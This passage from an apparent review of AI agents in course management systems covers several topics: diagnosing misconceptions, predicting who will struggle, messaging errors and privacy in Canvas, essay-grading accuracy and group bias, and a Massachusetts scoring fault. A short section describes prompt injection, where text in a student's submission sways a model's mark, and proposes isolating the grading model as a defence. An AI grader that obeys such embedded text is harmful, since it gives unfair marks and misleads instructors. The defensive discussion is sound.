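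The sample was chosen to include many hard cases, so the models might do better on ordinary ones. The transcripts also left out written work and what was on the screen. But an agent in an LMS often has less information than a transcript provides.

Models can show the opposite bias when they grade work. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that models flagged misconceptions in 5% to 7% of low-scoring university answers, compared with 15% to 31% for human instructors. The two studies may differ because the tutoring study asked models to pick a cause, while a model that is grading can list what an answer leaves out.

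Parker and Zavala-Cerna got much better ratings. They gave GPT-4o the question, the most common wrong answer and the lecture transcript, and experts rated the misconceptions it suggested as excellent for 45 of 48 questions. However, the experts were coauthors of the study. They judged whether a student might plausibly hold each misconception, and nobody asked the students whether they did.

A correct answer can hide a misconception too. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, describe a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because both numbers are negative. The answer, −3, is correct, but the same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Only 1.6% of the 20,964 real responses in their data combined a right answer with a misconception. The best model detected 51 of the 61 such cases in the test set but also wrongly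 flagged about 400 of the 2,221 students whose answers and reasoning were both sound. If an agent messaged every student this model flagged, it would be wrong about eight times for each time it was right.

#### Predicting who will struggle

Agents may also use a student's past answers to decide who needs help next. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the histories of real mathematics students and asked whether each student would get the next question right. Always predicting a correct answer would have been right 51.3% of the time, and the best model beat that by only about five percentage points. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, was right for 85.4% of the questions that students answered correctly but only 12.6% of those they got wrong, so it would have missed most of the students who were about to have trouble.

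In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026), models trained on student records predicted the answers of 1,600 students more accurately than much larger language models did. The smaller models reached 72% to 73% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 66.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini's score only equaled a baseline that ignored the individual student's history. These language models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may do better. Until someone tests them, a school that wants to know who will struggle has little reason to trust an agent's guess over a simple count of recent wrong answers.

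### Checks before the agent acts

The easiest check is for the agent to identify its source. Before it proposes a message or a new quiz, it can show the instructor the course, the term, the record's title, the date it read the record, and whether it used first or final attempts. An instructor who expected this year's quiz will notice "Fall 2023" at once. The agent should also list the students with no result, because the instructor may remember paper tests that aren't recorded in the LMS.

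The agent should calculate figures by running code on the records, and keep the counts behind each percentage. In LW-02, the average of 40.0% and 16.7% is 28.3%, but 49 of the 126 students in the two classes answered correctly, which is 38.9%. A program can calculate either figure without raising an error, so the instructor needs the counts to tell which one the agent used. Recalculating also won't detect that a figure came from the wrong source.

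Stating the sample size next to each result helps when the result comes from only six students, especially if the agent adds an uncertainty interval. "One of six correct, so the general rate is very uncertain" is harder to misread than "17% correct".

Asking a second model to confirm a diagnosis is a weaker check than it appears. A majority vote of Cohn and colleagues' three models agreed with the human labels no better than the best single model did. Reference material may help more. Imran and Bulathwela found that their best model wrongly flagged 18.0% of sound answers when given a mark scheme describing the expected method, down from 25.4% without it.

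When there is too little evidence, the agent should abstain by reporting that it can't tell and leaving the decision to the instructor. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that agents seek approval when evidence is insufficient. Giving the model the option to abstain may not be enough, since the models in the tutoring study had it and used it about half as often as the humans did. A fixed rule in the software could be more dependable. For example, it could block any claim about a lasting weakness that is based on fewer than 30 students, though the right cutoff depends on how serious a mistake would be.

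An agent that abstains can also collect more evidence. Imran and Bulathwela added a "needs clarification" category for correct answers whose explanations are too short to judge, and had the model write a follow-up question for some of these students. One type of follow-up is a similar problem on which the suspected wrong rule gives a wrong answer, such as (−5) − (−8) for the student above. They have not yet tried the follow-ups with students, but a short extra question would do less harm than a message about a misconception the student doesn't have.

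## Messages to the wrong students or with the wrong content

A message is often the first part of an agent's work that a student sees. The agent can write to the wrong students, or write to the right ones but get facts wrong, discourage them or reveal someone else's record. The models that Chen and colleagues tested averaged only 0.519 out of 1 on communication tasks, all of which used invented students.

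### Choosing the recipients

In the task labeled COMM-03, the instructor counts a student as at risk if their grade is below 50 or their attendance is below 40%. Three students meet this rule, and a fourth comes close:

| Student | Grade | Attendance | Part of the rule met | Should get a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stu_di | 25.5 | 22% | Both | Yes |
| stu_mn | 41.2 | 38% | Both | Yes |
| stu_be | 48.0 | 85% | Grade only | Yes |
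| stu_ss | 50.4 | 72% | Neither | No |

An agent that treated "or" as "and" would leave out stu_be, who comes to most classes but has a low grade.

Chen and colleagues write that an agent would wrongly contact stu_ss, whose grade is 50.4, if it used a cutoff of "50 or below" instead of "below 50". This is a mistake, because neither cutoff includes 50.4. The agent would also have to round the grade to 50. A student with exactly 50.0 would have tested the cutoff on its own.

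Another gap in the task is that an agent that never opened the attendance records would still choose the right recipients, because all three at-risk students have grades below 50. It might lose points, though, since model judges check whether its messages give the right evidence for each student.

A student who gets a warning by mistake may worry for no reason or even drop the course, but may also write back to ask about it. A student the agent misses doesn't know a message was due, so the instructor may not discover the error until the end of the term. Missed students are also harder to spot before the messages go out, because the list of proposed recipients that the instructor checks doesn't include them.

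Many requests, such as "contact anyone who might drop out", give the agent no exact rule, so it has to predict which students qualify. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models*, tested this with records from 186 students in an online course at a Chinese university. The models predicted whether each student would drop out from the student's conversations with the course's AI teachers. Given a few labeled examples, GPT-4 was correct in 92% of its warnings but found only 45% of the dropouts. In a class of 100 with 40 future dropouts, it would find 18, miss 22 and wrongly flag one or two other students.

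A smaller language model trained on the course's own records did much better than GPT-4. It found 91% of the dropouts, and 97% of its warnings were correct. These figures may be too high, because each student could supply several of the 1,201 prediction cases, and the same student may have appeared in both the training and test data. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might miss fewer students.

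An instructor who only wants to contact students below a certain score can do so without a language model. The "Message Students Who" feature in Canvas's gradebook selects students by a fixed rule and lets the instructor review the names. It can still lead to mistaken messages, as Instructure's *How do I send a message to students from the Gradebook?* explains. The option for students who haven't submitted an assignment includes those whose grade the instructor has already entered by hand, so a student who handed in the work on paper could get a reminder to submit it. The scores in the instructor's gradebook may also differ from those that students see, so a message could mention a grade of 48 when the student sees a different one.

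### What the class, the student and the adviser need

COMM-03 also requires the agent to write to three audiences. The class gets a general description of the problem, with no names or individual records. Each of the three at-risk students gets a private message with their own grade and attendance. The adviser, whom the task authorizes to see the details, gets a summary of all three.

An agent needs to write separate messages to the class and the adviser. If it posted the adviser's summary to the class, every number would be correct, but it would disclose three students' records to their classmates, which may break privacy law. If it sent the class notice to the adviser, the adviser wouldn't know whom to help. Some Canvas users have had the second problem without an agent. In a post on Instructure's forum, *Including Student email and name in "messages to observers" from Gradebook*, a user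 complains that gradebook messages to advisers don't automatically name the students concerned.

Leaving out names may not keep results private in a small class. In the probability task described earlier, only one of the six students in the 2024 class correctly answered the question on the law of total probability. If the agent announced that result to the class, the student who got it right could work out that all five classmates had got it wrong. "We will review the law of total probability this week" would be just as useful and would not reveal anyone's result.

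Private messages can also disclose too much. In another task, CE-01, three students submit programs that calculate factorials. Two programs work, but the third never stops when the input is 0. The agent should explain the fault privately to the student who wrote the third program and send the class a general reminder about the underlying concept. Chen and colleagues treat it as a leak if the agent privately messages all three students about the fault, because the diagnosis applies to only one of them. The other two might start looking for a bug that their programs don't have.

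An agent can also disclose a student's record by choosing the wrong message setting. Instructure's *Conversations*, the technical documentation for Canvas messages, describes a field called group_conversation. By default it is false, and Canvas sends each recipient a separate private message. If the agent sets it to true, all recipients may see every message and reply. The three students in COMM-03 would then learn about one another even if the text named nobody, and a student who replied to explain an illness would also be telling the other two.

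According to the same documentation, the field must be true when a message has more than 100 recipients. A program that messages a large course must also turn on a second setting, bulk_message, which the list of fields doesn't explain. An instructor with 300 students should try sending a bulk message to test accounts before letting an agent message the class. The recipients field also accepts a code for a whole course in place of a student's ID, so one wrong entry can send a private warning to everyone in the course.

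### Facts, tone and promises

Suppose the agent picks the right three students in COMM-03 and advises them all to attend class more often. This suits stu_di and stu_mn, but stu_be already attends 85% of the time. A student who is trying and still getting low marks could find that message very discouraging, and might conclude that the instructor hasn't noticed them at all.

A better message to stu_be would mention the good attendance and suggest something specific to work on. It should not predict failure, because being two points under a cutoff doesn't show that the student is "likely to fail", and saying so doesn't tell them what to do.

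An agent that tries to be encouraging can end up making promises. "Let's go over quiz 2 together this week" is kinder than a bare warning, but it commits the instructor to a meeting. An agent might also offer an extension or a chance to resubmit work. A student has good reason to rely on an offer made in the instructor's name. The instructor must then either honor an offer that other students didn't get or withdraw it from someone who is already struggling.

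Reassurance can be a promise too. Suppose stu_di's grade of 25.5 is the average on 60% of the course's marks, and the pass mark is 50. To pass, the student would need about 87% on the rest:

(50 − 0.6 × 25.5) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 87

Telling a student "There's still plenty of time to turn this around" would be misleading, and it could harm the student if the deadline for withdrawing from the course is near. The agent should do this calculation before it writes anything about a student's chances.

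Using personal details in messages may also discourage some students from asking questions later. The emails that Wang and colleagues generated drew on students' earlier conversations with the AI teachers, and could remind a student of a concept that had confused them. Some students would probably welcome this, but others may not have realized that anyone would use those conversations to write to them.

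### Why a message is hard to take back

An instructor who notices a mistake after sending a message can't remove it from students' inboxes. Instructure's *How do I delete a conversation as an instructor?* states that instructors can delete only their own copy. The technical documentation gives the same rule for programs, so an agent can't remove the message from students' inboxes either. If the agent deletes the message to try to fix the mistake, the students still have it and the instructor no longer has a copy.

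The text may also have left Canvas by then. By default, Canvas notifies users of new inbox messages immediately, according to Instructure's *Canvas Notifications*, a guide last updated in 2021. Emory University's *Conversations (Inbox / Messages)* describes the same default for email. Canvas can also send these notifications to a phone, and students can read and answer inbox messages without opening Canvas.

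Canvas delays some notifications in case the instructor makes further changes. It holds the notice of a manually graded submission for about 60 minutes and the notice of a changed grade for about 5. An instructor who enters a wrong mark may therefore have time to correct it before the email goes out. Inbox messages and announcements are not on the list of delayed notifications.

An announcement can also reach more people than the instructor expects. Observers, such as parents or advisers with access to the course, can get announcement notifications. Because IgniteAI Agent lets administrators post to several courses from one prompt, a single wrong date could mislead hundreds of students.

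A message can also arrive under the wrong subject line. If the instructor already has a private conversation with the student, Canvas normally adds the new message to it and ignores the new subject. A warning about attendance could then appear under the subject of an old exchange about a lab report, where the student may overlook or misunderstand it. The agent can avoid this by using a setting that forces Canvas to start a new conversation.

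The usual remedy is a second message correcting the first. This works fairly well for a wrong date, but it can't restore a student's privacy once classmates have seen their grade. The instructor also needs to know exactly who received the original, and Canvas's inbox hasn't always recorded that reliably. The University of Melbourne's *Record of recipient removed if user deletes message from Canvas Inbox* describes a fault, since resolved, that removed a recipient's name from the sender's list when that recipient deleted a group message. The agent's software should keep its own log of what it sent and to whom.

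### Trials with real students

Despite these risks, automated messages can help students. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026) ran randomized trials in two large online courses at Georgia State University, American government (1,568 students) and microeconomics (915 students). Half the students received two or three text messages a week about deadlines, missing work and sources of help, and could text questions to a chatbot that chose from prewritten answers.

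The texts raised the share of students who earned an A or a B by four percentage points, from 61%. This is a decent result for a cheap intervention, especially since the control group still got instructors' usual email reminders. The average numerical grade did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers found no effect on other courses or on the following semester. In microeconomics, women who got the texts had final grades seven points higher than women in the control group, while men's grades did not change. The government course showed no such difference between men and women, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

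A teaching assistant reviewed the chatbot's replies every day and answered the questions it couldn't match to a prewritten answer. An earlier pilot in spring 2021 had shown the need for this supervision. The chatbot often mistook questions about course due dates for questions about university deadlines, such as the one for financial aid, so a student who trusted its reply could have missed an assignment. This chatbot was not an autonomous agent, but an agent that searches several sets of records could confuse deadlines in the same way.

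A longer trial found less benefit. Mata, Russell and Page (2026), in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, followed two cohorts at California State University, Northridge for four years. The university assigned about 4,361 students to receive texts from a similar chatbot and 4,347 to a control group. The texts helped students complete administrative tasks with deadlines but had no detectable effect on their grades or whether they stayed enrolled.

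The messages may explain the difference. Northridge's texts came from the university and mostly concerned enrollment, money and campus life, while Georgia State's came from the course team and used each student's current course record. Meyer and colleagues also review earlier trials of emails to students, which had mixed results, and suggest that the sender and the degree of personalization matter. If they are right, an agent that reads the gradebook correctly and tailors each message to it could be useful.

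In the trial closest to an agent's work, by Wang and colleagues, a language model wrote personal emails to students whom the system had flagged as likely to drop out. The course had 14 logins in the three days before the emails and 25 in the three days after. Of the 17 students who logged in during the later period, eight had received an email. Those eight had been away for an average of 52.6 days, so it would be surprising if all of them had come back then by chance.

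Even so, the study is weak evidence that the emails worked. The researchers did not randomly withhold emails from some of the flagged students, so they can't tell how many would have returned anyway, perhaps because they had more time over the weekend. They acknowledge that the evaluation was limited and recommend larger controlled tests. Students who log in also may not finish the course. None of these trials measured how often an agent with access to an LMS writes to the wrong student.

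### Checks before sending

The most useful check is an exact list of recipients with the reason each was included, such as "stu_be: grade 48.0, below 50". A program should produce the list by applying the instructor's rule to every student in the course. The program should also show students just outside the cutoff and those with missing grades or attendance, because any student wrongly left out is likely to be among them. In COMM-03, the instructor would see stu_ss at 50.4 and could confirm that no message was due.

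Even if the approved list is correct, the agent may put the wrong IDs into the tool call. Just before the message is sent, a program can compare the IDs in the call with the list and block the message if they differ at all. It can also check that the call doesn't address a whole course and that the students won't see one another's replies.

Another program can search each private message for the names, email addresses and ID numbers of other students in the course. It should search attachments too, because an agent could write a message that names no other student but attach the spreadsheet it used to find at-risk students. The search will wrongly flag some ordinary words that are also names, such as "grace" and "will". It will also miss indirect descriptions like "your lab partner", so a person still has to read the more sensitive messages.

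To check the promises in a draft message, the agent can list every offer, date and deadline, with the syllabus entry or instructor's request that supports each one. If it can't find a source for an offer, it should remove the offer or ask the instructor. It should also wait to send a message about new practice materials until those materials exist.

Finally, the software can hold messages before sending them. The Canvas call for sending a message has no field for a delivery time, so the connector or agent would have to provide the delay. An hour would give the instructor a chance to cancel. After the delay, the program should apply the rule again to the current records. If the instructor has regraded a quiz and stu_be's grade has risen from 48.0 to 51, the program can drop that warning. The right delay depends on the message, since a reminder about a quiz that closes at midnight is no use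 the next morning.

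## Errors in deciding and recording grades

An agent that grades an essay decides on a mark and then records it in the gradebook, and either step can go wrong on its own. The agent might fairly give an essay 62 but enter the mark for another student, or it might give 58 to an essay that deserves 75 and record the 58 correctly. Comparing the gradebook with the agent's list of marks will catch the first mistake but not the second.

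Instructure's own agent doesn't change grades, but some of the connectors described earlier can mark work and post the results. Chen and colleagues score grading in simulated courses by whole task, so their scores don't separate choosing the wrong grade from recording a grade incorrectly. Studies that compare models with human markers on real student work give better evidence about how well models choose grades.

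### Measuring agreement between markers

Many of these studies report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of how closely two markers agree. To calculate it, take the difference between the two marks for each essay, square it, and average the squares. Then do the same for every possible pairing of one marker's marks with the other's, which gives the average to expect if the marks were matched up at random:

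QWK = 1 − (average squared difference on the same essays) ÷ (average squared difference between randomly paired marks)

As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the measure squares each error, one error of four marks counts as much as sixteen errors of one mark.

Suppose a teacher gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The average over all 16 possible pairings of a teacher's mark with a model's mark is 1.5, so QWK is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.89. Correlation is higher because it isn't reduced by the narrower spread of the model's marks, which are too high for the worst essay and too low for the best.

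*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies and reports agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), from 0.00 to 0.97. The paper uses a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is good, and anything higher is very good. It doesn't calculate an average, which would be of little use to an instructor when the range is so wide. Only seven of the studies used essays from courses in a subject such as physics. Most of the others tested language or writing skills, so they are a weaker guide to marking in a typical university course.

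### Accuracy at three universities

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked. They used 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model and the other 608 to test it. The table shows the range across the three models:

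| University | Assignments tested | QWK | Average error, in marks out of 100 | Same degree class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.48–0.61 | 5.0–6.3 | 55–62% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.35–0.41 | 5.1–5.9 | 48–57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.28–0.33 | 8.3–8.6 | 34–37% |

The average errors at Cambridge and Nottingham are similar, but QWK is much lower at Nottingham. Human marks there covered a narrower range, so an error of five marks changed the students' ranking more. A model with a QWK of 0.6 in one course therefore may not score 0.6 in another.

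Human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of British psychology degrees in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory units. The best model's rank correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) and just below it at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43). The comparison is rough because the 1997 figures come from other students' work and the three universities supplied only one agreed mark per assignment.

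The models' marks also clustered in the middle. On average, they were 11.6 points too high for assignments that humans had marked below 50 and 11.9 points too low for those with a First (70 or above, the top class of British degree). When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

Some bunching would appear even if the models were as good as a second human marker. Human marks include some luck, and an assignment with a very high mark probably benefited from it. If two human markers' marks correlate at 0.6 and are equally spread out, an assignment that the first marks 10 points above average will get about 6 points above average from the second. That would explain a drop of about 4 points, so luck probably accounts for less than half of the 12 points that the best students lost.

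Averaging the three models' grades didn't reliably help, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were independent. As with diagnoses of misconceptions, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a grade is right.

Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Giving the three models the full rubric made none of them more accurate and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. Telling them to avoid bunching their marks helped none of them and made Claude slightly worse. To find out whether a prompt works, an instructor has to try it on assignments from the same course that people have already marked. A few dozen assignments will reveal a large error but are probably too few to show which of two similar prompts is better.

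*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. It used 781 Estonian school essays from year 9 and 764 from year 12, each marked by two human assessors. Models could perform about as well as the assessors, and their scores tended to fall within the human range. However, these were trial exams, and some students wrote only a title or a few words. Such essays are easy to mark, and they widen the spread of scores, which tends to raise agreement statistics. Falling within the human range is also easy when the assessors disagree. In the most extreme case, one gave an essay 19 out of 27 and the other gave it zero.

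### Marking the same work again

A model can give the same assignment different marks when grading it more than once. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, using a setting that minimizes randomness. The marks hardly changed, with a reliability of 0.97 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. But near a boundary, a change of one mark is enough to change the degree class. The least stable model changed the class of 13% of the assignments at least once, which would be about 16 students in a class of 120.

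Other models have been less consistent. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) had models mark university essays three times and found mostly weak agreement between the rounds. The newer models or different settings may explain the difference.

Corsi and colleagues also started a fresh session for each assignment, so their results don't rule out one essay affecting another's grade. An agent that marks 50 essays in one session may still have the earlier essays in its context when it reads the later ones, and a run of excellent essays could make the next one look worse. An instructor could test for this by having the agent mark the same essays in a different order.

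### Differences between groups of students

A model can agree fairly well with human markers overall and still treat some groups of students differently. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came in equal numbers from speakers of 11 languages, and the model had been trained on 480 other essays with human scores. Its QWK with the human raters was 0.70, and it put 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as they did.

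When humans rated an essay low, the model put it in a higher band 52% of the time if the writer spoke a European language, but only 34% of the time if the writer spoke Chinese, Japanese or Korean. In all three bands, the model scored European-language speakers 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than the other group on a five-point scale.

This doesn't prove that the model was biased, because the public data give only a band for each essay, and each band covers a range of quality. Gayed points out that European-language writers may have been nearer the top of each band, in which case the model was partly detecting a real difference.

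An experiment that changes the wording of an answer but keeps its content can separate these explanations better. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two open-weight models this way and found that they marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing. The effect was much weaker in tasks with a definite right answer. For instance, a model would accept a correct solution to an equation whether the student wrote "subtract 5 from both sides" or something more casual. Marking an essay down for its language may be justified if the rubric awards marks for language, but it would be unfair in a history course where the rubric covers only argument and evidence.

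The model's scores may also depend on the writer's apparent background. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess whether American school students were native English speakers and, in a separate session, to score their essays. Scoring bias was larger where the model had guessed the student's language background correctly. But essays that reveal a non-native writer probably also contain more unusual phrasing, and the phrasing alone may explain the larger bias. Five of the six essay sets also had 60 or fewer non-native writers.

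Removing names before marking won't stop a model from grading groups of students differently, because the writing itself contains clues to a student's group. An instructor can check for this by comparing the model's errors across groups on work that people have already marked, although most single courses are too small to reveal a modest difference.

### Text that influences the marker

A model processes both its instructions and a student's submission as text, so text in the submission can change the mark without improving the work. This is called prompt injection, and Karjus and colleagues include it among the risks they evaluate for national exams.

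The risk is greater if the agent can also enter grades and send messages, because the text might affect those actions too. In a safer design, one model reads the essay and returns only a mark and comments, and a separate program with no access to the essay updates the gradebook. This limits the damage to one student's mark, though that mark could still be wrong.

### Writing the mark in the gradebook

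After deciding on a mark, the agent has to get several details right to record it. Settings vary between systems and courses, so an instructor should first try the agent on a test student.

| Part of the record | Example of a mistake | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Student | The agent enters a mark for another student with the same name | The student ID on the submission differs from the one in the gradebook |
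| Assignment | It enters the mark for the final essay under the draft | The two assignment IDs differ |
| Attempt | It marks a first attempt after the student has handed in a second | The latest submission is newer than the one the agent read |
| Points scale | It enters 8.5 out of 10 as 8.5 out of 100 | The gradebook shows 8.5%, not 85% |
| Late penalty | It deducts a penalty that the LMS also deducts | The final mark has lost more than one penalty |
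| Visibility | It enters provisional marks where students can see them | The marks appear in the test student's view |
| Course total | It tells a student their total before the LMS has added the new mark | The total changes when the agent reads it again |

When an agent grades in bulk, one mistake in matching marks to students can affect many of them. If it skips one row in a list of 50, every later student may get a neighbor's mark. The class average would barely change, so an instructor who looks only at the average won't notice. Matching marks to students by ID instead of by position prevents this.

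A mistake about the points scale can do a lot of damage to one student. Suppose the rubric is out of 10, the gradebook is out of 100, and the assignment is worth 20% of the course. A student earns 8.5 out of 10, and the agent enters 8.5 instead of 85. The student's course total falls by 15.3 points:

(85 − 8.5) ÷ 100 × 20 = 15.3

Suppose an agent enters a mark of 8.5 out of 10 as 8.5 out of 100, on an assignment worth 20% of the final grade. A student who should have finished with 72 would get 56.7. A range check won't stop this, since 8.5 is a valid mark out of 100. The opposite mistake, entering 85 for an assignment out of 10, is easier for software to catch because 85 exceeds the maximum.

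The drop can look even bigger during the term. If the gradebook counts only work that already has a mark, and this assignment makes up half of that work, the running total falls by 38.25 points. An agent that later searches for students at risk of failing could then wrongly send this student a warning, even though its arithmetic is correct.

A late penalty can be applied twice or not at all. Suppose the policy takes 10% off a late mark of 85, which leaves 76.5. If the agent enters 76.5 and the LMS then takes off another 10%, the student gets 68.85. If the agent and the instructor each assume that the other has applied the penalty, the student keeps the full 85. The agent should store the mark before the penalty, the penalty and the final mark separately, so that the instructor can see which of these happened.

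The course total can also hide a mistake, so it isn't enough to check that the total looks plausible. Some courses drop each student's lowest homework score. If the agent enters 8.5 instead of 85 for one homework, the LMS will probably drop the 8.5 and the total will look normal, but the student will have lost the chance to drop a score that really was low.

A better check is to save a list of the intended changes before entering any marks, including each student's ID, the assignment, the attempt and the percentage. Once the marks are entered, a program can reread the gradebook and compare it with the list. This will catch most recording mistakes if the list is right, but it won't catch a bad judgment, because the same bad mark will be in both the list and the gradebook.

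### One test result, three uses

The TeachArena task CE-01 requires the agent to judge work, record marks and write to students. Three students submit programs that calculate factorials, and one program fails when the input is 0.

The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the factorial of 0 is defined as 1. The student's faulty program finds each factorial by multiplying the number by the factorial of the number below it. It needs a base case, a value at which it stops, and the student set this to 1. The program works for 5 and 1, but if the input is 0, it moves on to −1, then −2, and never reaches 1.

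An agent that tested only the number 5 would give all three programs full marks, but running them with 0 reveals the fault. The mark should then reflect the failed test, the private feedback should tell the student that the program doesn't stop at 0, and the class reminder should explain base cases without identifying anyone.

If the agent judges the program again for each mark or message, the results can contradict one another. The student might get full marks along with a message about a serious fault, and wouldn't know which to believe. It is safer for the agent to save the result once, for example as "input 0: did not stop", and use it for everything that follows. If the instructor later finds that the test was faulty, the saved result also shows which mark and messages need correcting.

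The instructor's marking scheme must specify how many marks to deduct for a missing case, since the test result doesn't determine this. One failure among three programs is weak evidence that the whole class needs a reminder. In CE-01, the evidence for a class-wide reminder comes from earlier course records, where the score on the need for a base case was only 36 out of 120 (30%). Chen and colleagues require the agent to look up this record before it sends any messages about the problem. They also check the pattern of marks and who received each message.

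### The Massachusetts scoring error

In 2025, a testing contractor's automated scoring system gave wrong marks to about 1,400 essays in the MCAS, the state tests that Massachusetts students take each year. It was a dedicated scoring system rather than an agent in an LMS, but the case shows how hard a rare error can be to find.

Massachusetts scores student essays with the help of an automated system trained on essays that people have scored. The system gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people check 10% of them, according to *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), a page by the state's education department (DESE). In grade 10, every essay gets one automated score and one human score.

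A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, when schools were reviewing preliminary results. A Boston.com article, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), reports that an assistant superintendent then re-marked three essays. Two of the original scores were off by one or two points, and the third essay went from 0 out of 7 to 6. The contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the department said the problem was resolved in early August.

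The department blamed a temporary "technical issue" and gave no more detail, so it isn't clear whether the system misjudged the essays or recorded the wrong scores. The department's figures also seem inconsistent, though the total may be right. It counted 1,400 affected essays out of 750,000 in 145 districts, which is nearly ten per district, but described this as an average of one or two students per district.

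About one essay in 540 was affected. If humans checked a random 10% of the essays, their sample of 75,000 would have included about 140 faulty scores. Even if they disagreed with all 140, the overall agreement rate would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. A reviewer who looked at the largest disagreements one by one would have been much more likely to spot a zero that should have been a six.

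A report to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) described very high agreement between automated scoring and expert scorers in an early pilot. A pilot can show that a system usually judges essays well, but this sort of technical fault may appear only years later.

Scoring errors also happen without automated scoring. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas changed scores on its state tests in 11 districts, and that its automated scoring engine had graded none of the affected answers. Schools may still trust the engine less. Requests to rescore the Texas tests nearly tripled in a year as more schools sought reviews of computer-graded answers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). These requests use up some of the time that automation was supposed to save, though they aren't evidence that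 the original scores were wrong.

### The case for AI marking

The best argument for AI marking is that it lets instructors set work they would otherwise not have time to mark. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a university course on the theory of computation that replaced lectures with self-directed study and a weekly test. A model read the scanned answers, compared them with a solution, suggested marks and passed uncertain cases to the instructor. Students got feedback in time to use it the following week.

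Liu and colleagues estimate that a later run of the course would take the instructor 4 to 5 hours a week, compared with 7 to 10 for a traditional course. These are planning estimates, and they include time saved on preparing materials. The course was small, with 18 to 24 students taking each test, and the report gives no measure of how accurate the marks were.

The test design also made marking errors less harmful. Students could earn up to 130 points, but only the first 100 counted, and 80% of the recorded scores were at least 100. If the model wrongly took 5 points from a student with 115, the credited score stayed at 100. Other instructors could do the same, with or without AI.

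Consistency is another advantage, because human marking is less consistent than many students probably assume. In Estonia's 2024 national exam, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third assessor because the first two disagreed by more than 30%. Of the 96 students who appealed, 60% got a higher score. Students who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this doesn't mean that 60% of all marks were too low.

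But consistent marks can still be wrong. Averaging the marks of a harsh human marker and a generous one cancels some of the error. If a model pulls every excellent essay towards 60, marking the essays again with the same model won't help, and the results from the three universities suggest that switching to another model may not help much either. Students can't avoid the error by taking a different course if every course uses similar models.

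Automated marking also faces a legal objection in the EU, where the AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Karjus and colleagues conclude that fully automated marking of important exams there, without meaningful human control, isn't acceptable. They favor using models to support human assessors, who remain responsible for the final score.

AI marking is therefore easiest to justify for frequent, low-stakes work with clear right answers, especially if students would otherwise get no feedback, and hardest to justify for essays that decide a degree class. An instructor who still wants help with those essays could mark them first and then ask a model to point out where its marks differ widely. This saves less time, but it avoids the risk that the instructor's mark will drift towards the model's suggestion. Instructors who let a model mark first should check some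 of the middling marks as well as the extreme ones, because a model's marks can bunch in the middle, even for the best and worst essays.

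## Quizzes that miss the diagnosed misconception

An instructor learns little from even a perfectly marked quiz if it asks the wrong questions. Suppose an agent has worked out from earlier answers that many students square each term in a bracket separately, writing (x + 3)² = x² + 9 instead of x² + 6x + 9. The instructor wants a short quiz to find out who still makes this mistake, and the agent writes, "What is the value of (x + 3)² when x = 0?" Both expansions equal 9 when x = 0, so students who make the mistake can still answer correctly.

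This question is clear and on topic, and its answer key, 9, is correct. But the false rule also gives 9, because the term it leaves out, 6x, is zero when x is zero. Students with the misconception get full marks, and the instructor may conclude that they no longer have it.

| Question | Correct rule | False rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value when x = 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Value when x = 1 | 16 | 10 |
| Expand (x + 3)² | x² + 6x + 9 | x² + 9 |

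Asking students to expand (x + 3)² is better than asking for its value at x = 1, because it makes them do the step they get wrong. The correct and mistaken rules give different values at x = 1, but a student can add 1 and 3, square the result and get 16 without expanding anything.

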